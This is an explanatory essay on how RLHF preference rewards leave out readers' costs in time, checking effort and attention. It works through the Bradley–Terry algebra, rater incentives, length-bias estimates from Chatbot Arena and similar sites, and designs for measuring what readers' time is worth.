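# Reader costs that preference rewards leave out: length, checking effort and attention

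## What preference rewards are, and what a reader pays for an answer

A preference reward is a score that a computer gives a piece of text, based on what it has learned from people's choices between alternative texts. Companies that build chat assistants use these scores to train large language models, the programs that write the assistants' answers. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers want the score to measure quality, but it doesn't separately count the time and effort a reader spends on an answer. Researchers are increasingly studying how much that omission matters.

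*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) shows how four assistants answered the question "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", which needs only a one-word answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2, a much newer model from a Chinese company, gave the name, four bulleted facts about the planet's size, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, and a closing sentence calling Jupiter the king of the planets. A paid rater asked to choose between these two replies may well pick DeepSeek's, because it is correct and looks thorough, and reading a few extra lines is part of the rater's job. Someone who needed the name for a crossword would probably prefer the one-word reply.

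A rater is a person, or often another model, who compares answers to produce training or evaluation data. A reader is the person who uses the answer.

### From two answers to a score

The training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with a language model that had already learned to answer requests by imitating human-written replies. The model wrote between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

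A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose. It doesn't include the rater's reasons or how close the choice was.

Next comes the reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to give any answer a single score. It is typically a language model with its final layer replaced, so that a number comes out instead of a next word. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these scores to the raters' choices:

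P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model gives the long Jupiter reply 1.5 and the one-word reply 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will pick the long reply with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 0 would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give 88%. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the long reply and 1.31 if the rater picked the short one. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. This method is logistic regression on score differences.

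Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues chose one by setting the average score of their human-written answers to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measure. The score reflects whatever aspects of the answers the raters responded to. If they responded to apparent thoroughness but not to the reader's time, the score includes that thoroughness and has no obvious way to account for the time.

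In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps prevent strange text that an imperfect reward model can score highly. No person rates the answers during this step, so a quirk in the reward model can affect everything the language model writes.

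In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) print some answers from before and after this kind of training. Asked why adults don't roll off the bed, the model first answered in a single sentence about muscle memory. After training, it wrote seven sentences, with roughly six times as many words, and brought in discomfort, the danger of falling, medical conditions and medication. The longer answer starts by crediting muscle control but concludes that the reason is mostly "choice and comfort", so the reader gets more text and a less settled explanation.

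*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a newer method of the same name (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method rests on an equation that recovers the reward from the language model's own probabilities, so DPO still has an implicit score, derived from the same labels.

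Preference training is only one part of how developers finish a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps revising, Lambert (2025) places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. He says preference training mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to put into rules. One would therefore expect it to shape how much a model writes. He also lists length bias, the tendency for longer answers to score higher than their extra content justifies, among the method's known difficulties.

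### What the reader pays

Reader cost is the time and effort an answer requires of its reader. There are at least four kinds, and they do not always rise and fall together.

Most obviously, an answer takes time to read. Borisov and colleagues measure this indirectly. For each of their questions, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user, and then counted how many characters a model wrote beyond it. Some of the surplus is padding, words an editor could remove without making the answer less correct, clear or sufficient. Character counts only roughly reflect reading time, though, because people skim. DeepSeek's reply names Jupiter at the start, so a reader can stop there. Ouyang and colleagues reproduce an InstructGPT reply that the reader has to finish to get the answer. The question was what happens if you fire a cannonball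 directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The reply begins with a claim that nobody could predict this accurately, goes through the weight of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between them, and gives the likely result, an obliterated pumpkin, only in its closing words.

Checking effort is the work a reader does to find out whether an answer is right. "Jupiter" is one claim. The bulleted version adds a diameter, a comparison of masses, a chemical composition and the age of a storm. Borisov and colleagues describe the additions as factually consistent, but a reader has to look them up or trust the source. *PA-User* (2026), a computer simulation of people who encounter AI-generated content, models the limits on checking by giving its simulated user an effort budget between 0 and 1. Each check uses some of the budget, harder items use more, and the budget recovers a little after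 each session. If checking an item of middling difficulty used 0.2 (an illustrative figure), a full budget would cover five checks, and the user would have to accept or reject the sixth item without checking it. The budget is an assumption of the simulation, not a measurement of people, but it shows why ten extra correct statements might still do harm: a reader can use up checks on them and have none left for the one statement that is wrong.

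Cognitive load is the demand that a text makes on the reader's limited working memory and attention, including the work of sorting what matters from what does not. Even a short text can demand a lot. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests whether models stay within the line of explanation that a question asks for, as when a student wants the fall of Rome explained on economic grounds only. On the simplest questions, GPT-5 covered 92.5% of the requested explanations, but only 44% of the explanations it included were ones the question had asked for. When GPT-5 was given documents containing just the relevant facts, its answers shrank from about 465 tokens to 206 (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the share of explanations that had been asked for rose only to 49%. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders on about 83% of individual decisions.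 The study did not measure how much effort readers spent sorting the explanations, so that effort is inferred from the content of the answers.

The remaining kind is work passed to a third person. Someone asks an assistant for a report and forwards it to a colleague, or asks for a program and submits it for review. The request took a minute, but the colleague or code reviewer, who had no say in it, has to read and check the result. Raters can't easily take this work into account. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters could not see the contexts in which an answer would appear, and that what OpenAI's customers want may differ from what those customers' own users want.

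The money and electricity spent on an answer are separate from the effort of reading it. Most providers charge by the token, so surplus text costs somebody money. The distinction matters because many recent models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length. Hidden reasoning takes computation, and perhaps some of the user's patience, but nobody has to read it. Borisov and colleagues leave hidden reasoning tokens out of their counts wherever a provider reports them separately. On that basis, GPT-5.2 wrote a typical surplus of 87 characters with its reasoning mode off and 90 with it on, a difference well inside the margin of error. A model can reason for far longer without its visible answer growing. However, once a product displays the reasoning and the user relies on it, it becomes visible text like any other.

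### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who complain about wordy assistants tend to treat three claims as one: that answers are long, that scores favour length by more than it is worth, and that readers are worse off. Someone could accept any one of these and doubt the other two.

The easiest claim to establish is that answers are long. Borisov and colleagues put 304 prompts to 76 models, using factual questions, requests for a single line of code, and inputs too vague to answer with anything except a request for clarification. They took each model's median surplus in each category and averaged the three. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest average, at 23 characters. GPT-4 had 51, and GPT-5.2 ranked ninth with 87. Across the 57 models with known release dates, surplus text rose only slightly with time (a correlation of 0.21). The models were those available around the end of 2025, and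 the researchers picked every prompt because a short answer suffices, so the results don't cover questions that need a page. They also don't establish what causes the surplus. GPT-3.5-Turbo belongs to the family behind the first ChatGPT, and according to Lambert, OpenAI attributed that product's success in large part to RLHF. Preference training therefore evidently does not have to produce answers like the Jupiter list.

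It is harder to tell whether scores favour length beyond its worth, because longer answers are often better. In another pair of answers from Singhal and colleagues, a multiple-choice question asks which mixture a magnet will separate. The short answer, from before preference training, wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. The long answer, from after it, correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and also discussed the options it had rejected. A rater who prefers the long answer is right, even though a reader could have done without most of it. In one of their datasets, where people had compared answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if length were all one knew about the two answers, that win rate would correspond to a score gap of about 0.23 in favour of the longer one. How much of that gap is bias depends on what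 the extra words were worth, which a win rate doesn't measure. To identify bias, an investigator has to hold the content fixed or find some other way to separate its effect from that of length.

To find out whether readers are worse off, researchers have to observe actual readers, including how long they take, which errors they catch and what they can do afterwards. Counting characters or inspecting scores won't settle it, because readers can skip what they don't need and may benefit from some of the extra content. Lambert compares a one-sentence reply about sleeping better with a structured plan that has headings and bullets, and a person who has slept badly for months might be glad of the plan. Readers could also be losing time even if no scoring model had a length bias, because the typical rater may value extra content that is of no use to them.

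Five kinds of evidence bear on these claims, each with limits. Theory can establish what a score fitted to choices can contain, but not how large any effect is in practice. Audits of raters and reward models measure how choices and scores change with length, without measuring the effect on readers. Controlled experiments that time or test people as they use answers can isolate a cause, though usually on small and somewhat artificial tasks. Records from workplaces that already use AI output, such as hours spent reviewing code, come from work with real stakes, but many other things in a workplace change at the same time. In surveys, recipients report how much time and effort the output takes, and people don't always judge accurately where their time went.

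## Why choosing between two answers does not record the reader's time

Suppose that a reader's time has a price. The value of an answer y to that reader is then

U(y) = B(y) − w·T(y)

where B(y) is the benefit the reader gets from the answer, T(y) is the time it takes, and w is what that reader's time is worth per hour. T includes checking and sorting as well as reading. It counts only time that the reader really spends, so a paragraph that everyone skips adds almost nothing. The rater's score for the same answer has a similar form:

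S(y) = B′(y) − k·T(y)

Here B′ is the benefit as the rater sees it, and k is how much the rater takes off for each hour the answer would cost a reader. If k equals w and B′ equals B, the rater's score is the reader's net value, and developers have nothing to fix. The trouble starts when k is smaller than w. (This model and the argument from it are a simple construction, not a published result, though parts of the argument have close relatives in the literature.)

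At 240 words a minute, two correct answers to the same question, one of 120 words and one of 400, take 30 and 100 seconds to read. Suppose the extra text is worth 40 cents to any reader, perhaps because it occasionally prevents a mistake. If the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, the additional 70 seconds cost about 58 cents, so the long answer leaves the reader about 18 cents worse off. At $15 an hour, the same 70 seconds cost about 29 cents, and the reader gains about 11 cents. The reader breaks even when 70 seconds are worth 40 cents, or roughly $20.57 an hour.

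A rater who deducts nothing for reading time (k = 0) prefers the long answer by 40 cents, regardless of who will read it. If k is only $5 an hour, the deduction is about 10 cents and the long answer still wins by 30. If the rater judges the benefit correctly, extra text wins whenever its benefit per hour of reading exceeds k, but it helps the reader only when that benefit exceeds w, the value of an hour of the reader's time. Extra text whose benefit per hour falls between k and w therefore earns a higher score but leaves the reader worse off.

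Researchers have begun to define objectives of this kind for a related problem, the questions that AI agents ask users during a task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, define a user's utility as the task reward minus λ times an attention cost, where λ is the reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. Because λ is unknown and varies between users, they report reward and cost separately and give the λ at which two policies break even. In their customer-service simulations, limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the attention cost by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward, a trade whose value to a user depends on λ.

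### More labels do not recover the price

In statistics, data identify a quantity if enough of the data would determine its value. Preference labels do not identify w if k is zero.

The Bradley–Terry formula is one case of a general rule that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out: the probability of choosing one answer over another is F(difference in scores), where F is some increasing function. Putting in the rater's score gives

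P(long preferred) = F(ΔB′ − k·ΔT)

where Δ means the long answer's figure minus the short one's. With k at zero, this reduces to F(ΔB′), and w appears nowhere in it. Imagine two products with the same prompts, answers and raters, one serving people whose time costs $15 an hour and the other serving people at $30. Their labels follow exactly the same probabilities. Any procedure for estimating w from the labels would have to treat the two products alike, so it couldn't be right about both. A million more labels would make the estimate of ΔB′ more precise without narrowing down w at all. Choosing a different F doesn't help, since w is missing from what goes into it, and neither does direct preference optimization, which learns from the same labels.

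If k is above zero, the labels reflect some charge for time, but they show only the net result. Suppose the raters' choices imply a net advantage of 40 cents for the long answer. The raters may value the extra text at 40 cents and their reading time at nothing, or they may value the text at 98 cents and subtract 58 cents for reading time at $30 an hour. Both accounts predict the same choices. To adjust the score for a busier reader, a developer would need to know which is true, and could tell only by making an assumption about B′ or collecting another kind of data.

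The nearest published result concerns the rater's attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice, which equal the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model, as η + β·Δ*. Δ* is the difference in value that a rater would find after full deliberation, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default pull, such as a liking for a familiar format. Labels reveal only the sum, so an even split might mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better and the raters missed it. Xing proves that for any proposed set of values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so neither a larger reward model nor more labels can determine which values are correct.

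Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In one version of Xing's example, answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to spot. The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the idealised case, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. Here that average is 60% for A and 64% for B. So if thoroughness is easy to see and accuracy is hard to see, a thorough answer can outrank a more accurate one even though most raters got each comparison right.

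Xing looked for traces of this in 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single underlying score, the log-odds would sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, apart from sampling noise. The part that did not cancel made up 4.2% of the signal, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with noise alone. That rules out a single score at the 1% significance level, but the misfit was small, and pooling different prompts and voters could produce it without lapses of attention.

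Closer attention alone wouldn't make raters account for the reader's time. Xing's Δ* is the value a rater would reach under the criterion the developer intended. If that criterion leaves out the minutes a reader will spend, even a perfectly attentive rater will leave them out.

### The rater has already spent the time

There is a plain reason to expect k to be near zero, and it comes from the order of events. A rater who reads both answers has spent T(short) + T(long) before choosing, and neither choice gives any of it back. Let c be the price of the rater's own time. Then the rater's payoffs are

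choosing the long answer: B′(long) − c·[T(short) + T(long)]

choosing the short answer: B′(short) − c·[T(short) + T(long)]

The rater reads both answers before voting, so the time terms cancel when the payoff for one vote is subtracted from the payoff for the other, however large c is. A rater who resents the time the long answer took gets none of it back by voting against it. A reader who receives only one answer spends time only on that answer, so the difference in time remains.

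Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, paid online workers to say which of two web documents was more relevant to a search query. Workers had to read both documents before they could press a button to see the options. When they had to name a winner, a comparison took 34.17 seconds on average, of which 1.79 came after they pressed the button, so about 95% of the time passed before they could choose. Other rating jobs may not enforce that order, and a web document is not an assistant's answer. With long answers, though, the reading can take minutes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds for an ordinary comparison and attributes this to annotators having to read a difficult query and both long responses carefully. Asking them to mark individual passages as well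 added only 9% to the time.

Reading time cancels out exactly only if raters read both answers in full, whichever one they choose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to show that some raters skim or reread parts of the text. A rater who gives up on the long answer halfway through and picks the short one saves time by that choice.

The way annotators are paid removes much of what is left. *What if you said that differently?* (2023), a study of how people respond to a model's explanations, paid its annotators $15 an hour, with bonuses if the work took longer than expected, so they were paid for extra time spent reading. Hui and Berberich paid by the page of tasks and set the rate so that each document read earned $0.0083. A slow comparison then lowers the worker's hourly earnings, but the worker can respond by reading faster and voting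 on the basis of that faster reading. Payment by the task can thus lower Xing's β and leave k at zero.

Even when the price of a label depends on the length of the text, it need not affect which answer the rater chooses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human raters with model raters, estimated the cost of a human label from Google Cloud's price of about 11 cents per 50 words. Labelling a task with 304 words to read cost $0.67 with a human rater and $0.06 with a language model. The developer pays more when the answers are longer, but the charge is the same whichever answer wins. A model rater doesn't lose working time to a long answer, so it can penalise length only if its instructions or training lead it to.

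Raters also seldom act on the answers they approve, so if the long answer contains a wrong dosage or a line of code that fails intermittently, someone else discovers it. The checking part of T may therefore be much larger for the reader than for the rater, who can prefer an answer full of factual claims without verifying any of them. B′ may be unreliable as well. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often form an opinion on the spot because someone has asked for one. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That figure concerns harm and can't be applied to length, but it weakens the assumption that a choice reveals a settled view of what the extra text is worth.

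### Theories that put the reader's effort in

Several older theories already treat the recipient's effort as a separate factor, and each adds detail about T or w that the formula does not specify.

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of its recipients, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that recipients bear most of the cost of information, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He suggested that his friends work out what a newspaper cost them once they included the time they spent reading it. He reported that the result alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel, and he allowed that the benefits might still outweigh the costs. This is the same comparison as in the net-value formula, where B can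 still win. According to *Attention economy*, an account of his ideas by the bank UBS, Simon also proposed time as the unit for measuring attention.

Simon also argued that a new information system reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. He gave the example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods. The office installed faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials could read any faster. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) includes some of the discussion that followed Simon's talk. The political scientist Karl Deutsch replied that paying attention involves noticing something, tracking it, interpreting it, deciding on a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. On his account, T continues well after the reader reaches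 the last word. Deutsch also defended redundancy, because people need remembered background to interpret anything new, and heavy cutting can remove it.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) applies an economic model of the same scarcity to scientific papers. Readers have limited attention and decide from an author's reputation whether to verify a paper. As writing takes less effort, they verify a narrower range of authors, ignoring outsiders and no longer checking insiders. If AI reduces the attention needed for a check twice as fast as it reduces the effort of writing, the outcome reverses and readers eventually verify every paper. The result depends on the effort of writing relative to the effort of checking, and preference labels don't record either.

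Linguistics offers a clear example of equal benefit and unequal effort. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) holds that, other things being equal, an utterance is more relevant if it yields more worthwhile conclusions and less relevant if it takes more effort to process. Mary, who is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask what is for dinner. He could tell her that they are serving chicken. He could also tell her that either they are serving chicken or 72 minus 26 is not 46. The statements are logically equivalent, so Mary can draw the same conclusions from both, but the second makes her do a subtraction first. In the notation above, ΔB is zero and ΔT is positive, so every reader with a positive w prefers the plain version.

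Wilson and Sperber would not fully accept that notation. They treat relevance as comparative, and think it highly unlikely that people compute numerical values for effect and effort as they read. A dollar figure for w is therefore an observer's summary of how somebody trades benefit against time. Their theory also suggests that padding has a cost besides time. They argue that listeners are entitled to presume that whatever a speaker deliberately communicates is worth processing. Whether readers extend that presumption to a chat assistant is an open question, but if they do, they will look for a point in padding that has none.

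The psychologists Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card borrowed their account from foraging theory in biology, which deals with how long an animal should stay in one patch of food before moving on. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) models how people divide their time between sources, guess a source's worth from cues such as a link's wording, and choose which items to pursue. They had earlier defined a source's profitability as the value of the information gained per unit cost of processing it, a definition quoted in Pixelcharmer's *Cognitive Models for Web Design*.

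That is a ratio, while U is a difference, and the two can rank answers differently. Suppose the short answer in the worked example is worth 60 cents and the long one a dollar. The short answer yields 2 cents per second of reading and the long one yields 1, so the short answer has the higher ratio for every reader. Yet a reader whose time is worth $15 an hour does better with the long one. The two measures can be reconciled by considering only the additional 70 seconds, which yield 40 cents, or about $20.57 an hour. The reader should spend those seconds on the long answer if that rate is higher than what they could gain elsewhere. We can therefore define w without referring to anyone's salary, as the rate at which the reader could be gaining something elsewhere.

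The remaining theory explains why leaving T out of the score matters more once training starts. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure one part of the work but not another. A strong bonus for the measured part draws the worker's effort away from the rest. In their well-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores neglects whatever the tests miss. In some jobs the employer does better to pay a flat wage.

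A language model in training doesn't have a limited amount of effort to divide, so the parallel is loose, but the incentive works the same way. At 240 words a minute, each word takes a quarter of a second to read, which costs a reader whose time is worth $30 an hour about a fifth of a cent. The best answer for that reader ends when the next word would be worth less than that. If k is zero, the score keeps rising as long as another word adds any apparent benefit. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model, or the raters' own sense that an answer is too long, discourages longer answers.

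### Reasons to think that raters do count time

Raters do feel that an answer has gone on too long, and that feeling is the best reason to doubt that k is exactly zero. The cancellation above describes a rater who calculates, but people also judge by how an experience felt. A tedious answer may lose votes even though raters have finished reading it by the time they vote. Raters can also imagine the person who asked, and they know what it is like to want one fact and get a page.

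People seem able to judge another person's effort fairly well when researchers ask about it directly, but an ordinary preference label doesn't require that judgment. Zhang and colleagues showed annotators pairs of conversations in which an agent had asked the same number of questions, and asked which had demanded more of the user. Leaving out ties, the annotators agreed with the calculated attention cost 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That measure combined how hard the questions were to read with how avoidable they were, so the result doesn't isolate reading time.

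Developers can ask raters to consider length. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (2025) lists verbosity as a separate attribute for HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, on a scale from 0 for the bare essentials to 4 for extensive elaboration. Instructions can also tell raters to favour the shorter of two equally good answers. This makes k positive, which is an improvement and is enough to get the right choice in the dinner example. When the longer answer also contains more, the instruction has to specify how much extra content justifies each extra second of reading. Someone at the company then picks k, which matches the reader's w only by luck or if they have measured w. A verbosity rating has a similar gap, since it describes how expansive an answer is but not how much the extra length matters to the reader.

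People who vote on their own questions, as many visitors to Chatbot Arena presumably do, are in a better position than hired raters because they know why they asked, may use the answer, and aren't paid by the hour. But they still read two answers before they vote, and the vote reflects that time only if it irritated them or they thought ahead to reading similar answers. Rating a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down avoids the double reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* raises the possibility of having actual users mark the passages they liked or disliked, which could show where they thought their time was wasted.

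A k of zero can also be harmless because, as Singhal and colleagues caution, raters may have good reason to prefer the longer answer. If the extra text in the worked example had been worth 60 cents instead of 40, both readers would have gained from it, so the rater's vote for the long answer would have been right. Ignoring time produces a wrong label only when the extra benefit is positive but smaller than the cost of the time. The algebra can't show how often that happens with real answers and real readers.

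### Data that would reveal the price of time

The easiest addition would be response times. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about how large the difference was (0.0001 bits), whereas the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was widest. Xing notes that rating platforms typically record response times already and could release them. For written answers, these times would help to measure T and to distinguish a close call from a difference that raters overlooked. They would not reveal w, because knowing that someone spent 100 seconds on an answer does not show what those seconds were worth.

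To learn w, an experimenter has to make readers give something up. In one design, readers get ten minutes, a list of questions and a payment for each one they get right. For each question, they can open either a short or a long answer, with the word counts shown. Reading a long answer leaves less time for later questions, so their choices show how much content they will forgo to save time. The resulting estimate of w applies to that deadline, and the same people may be more patient when they are not rushed.

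A price per word would be more exact. Readers see both lengths, open only one answer, and pay p cents more for the long one. Their choices then follow

P(long) = F(a·[ΔB − w·ΔT − p])

where a is how sharply choices respond to a difference of one cent. Changing p while everything else stays fixed reveals a. Changing the reading time while the content stays fixed reveals a·w, and dividing one by the other gives w. The hard part is to change the time without changing the benefit, and padding is useful here for once. An experimenter can take the 120-word answer, stretch it to 400 words with no new content, tell readers so, and offer them money to read all of it. With ΔB at zero, the smallest payment a reader will accept is w·ΔT, apart from any dislike of the prose itself. The reader at $30 an hour would ask for 58 cents, and the reader at $15 would settle for 29.

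## What raters' choices show about their taste for long answers

Raters often decide before they reach the end of an answer. To see what raters read, de Langis and colleagues blurred the text on the screen and had raters uncover it a small patch at a time by moving the mouse. They recruited 300 people online and gave each ten pairs of answers, so that three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The pairs in the resulting dataset, PreferRead, came from a public set of conversations that Anthropic, an AI company, collected to train helpful assistants. The answers averaged about 136 words, and the instructions asked raters to read both answers in a pair carefully before deciding which was more helpful.

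The researchers counted a word as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, raters covered 55% of the words in the answers. Even a thorough reading would fall well short of 100%, because people pass over words such as "a" and "the", and labels they can predict, too quickly for those words to count. So raters didn't necessarily ignore the other 45%. They covered only 59% of the prompt, even though they had to understand it to do the job.

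The position of the skipped words is better evidence that raters stop early. Raters rarely skipped anything at the start of an answer and skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected answer and 15.6 of the chosen one. If 45% of an average answer went uncovered, that would be about 60 words, so these counts must use a narrower definition of skipping, which the paper doesn't give. De Langis and her co-workers suspect that raters recognise the worse answer early and stop reading it. Raters could also reject an answer because they have lost patience with it.

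A rater can give an answer credit for its length without having read the extra text, because the screen showed how much text each answer contained before the rater uncovered any of it. Raters who skip the ending won't see padding or mistakes there. They also spend no time on it, so they have even less reason to hold it against the answer than raters who read everything. PreferRead doesn't establish that raters rewarded unread text, because it doesn't report whether length swayed the people who skipped the most. Pairs of raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%, so skimming had no visible effect on agreement. But two raters who both judge answers by length will also agree with each other.

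PreferRead excluded the longest tenth of items to spare its raters, and no answer in the sample ran past 338 words. Raters skipped more towards the end of an answer, so they would probably skip more in longer answers, but PreferRead can't confirm that. Reading with a mouse is also slower than ordinary reading, which some people complained about in a pilot, and this may encourage people to skip.

Records of what raters read are also a poor guide to their motives. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the choices of individual trained annotators from examples of their earlier choices. On judgments of helpfulness, the models were right 50.1% of the time. Adding logs of what each annotator had inspected, and for how long, lowered accuracy to 49.2%, while adding the annotator's spoken reasons raised it to 53.7%.

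### Estimating the taste for length from public votes

Public voting sites collect many more choices than a laboratory can. Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model one strength score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the group that ran the site, explains how it added terms for style, a method it calls style control. (A related correction produces length-controlled AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark.) With length as the only style term, the formula becomes

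P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(A) − β(B) + γ·z)))

The two β values are the models' strengths, z is the difference in length between their answers, and γ measures how strongly votes are associated with length after accounting for the models' strengths. To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescales z so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes. The regression jointly estimates γ, the models' strengths, and similar coefficients for headings, lists and bold text.

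The 2024 estimate of γ for length was 0.249. With that value, the formula predicts that if two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer will win about 56% of the time. The largest formatting coefficient, for lists, was 0.031, an eighth as large. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported almost the same figures for length and formatting after adding terms for emoji and tone.

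Newer estimates come from a much smaller arena, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point, and visitors at a conference and online compared the models. The researchers fitted the same four style terms to two rounds of votes.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | LMArena, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Huang and colleagues, round 2 |
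|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The newest figures don't support a general rule that length matters more than formatting. In the first round, lists and bold text both had larger coefficients than length, whose 95% interval (−0.036 to 0.370) included zero. In the second, length had the largest coefficient, with an interval of 0.242 to 0.559. These estimates come from 795 and 1,096 votes respectively, which helps explain why they vary so much.

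Another reason is that long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the regression has to divide the credit among features that usually appear together. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found the same overlap in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. With formatting alone in the model, a standard deviation more bold text went with 20.4% higher odds of winning. After they added length and several measures of language, this fell to 11.0%, and the figure for length was 8.3%. (They scaled the raw difference between answers rather than the relative one, so these numbers can't be set beside those in the table.)

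The correction can greatly change a ranking. On the live French leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and moved Mistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, from second to 28th. Chatbot Arena has shown the corrected ranking by default since May 2025.

In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive ones. Its share rose from 57% when the two lengths were within a factor of 1.2 to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, so hurried clicking does not explain the preference. PreferRead shows, though, that people with time to read everything may not do so.

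Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a site where the company interrupts people's own conversations to ask which of two replies they prefer. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In English, 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, or about six minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Users also favoured replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but says that something it didn't measure could be responsible. Both replies load side by side, so users wait for the slower one whichever they choose, which would explain why slow replies weren't penalised but not why they were favoured.

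Raters may not think of length as something they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI responses with how they rate them. Length was not among the priorities in the survey, yet it had the strongest association with the ratings. Each standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. In later turns, where both responses came from the same model, the weight for length was still positive but smaller, at 1.84. Raters may therefore appear to favor length partly because they prefer the models that write longer responses.

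### Model raters and the amount of information

Many developers now use language models as raters, and early tests suggested that these models favoured length even more than people did. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog about Hawaii. They then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to compare pairs of these answers, showing it each pair in both orders. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. This result alone proves little, since the longer answers may have been better.

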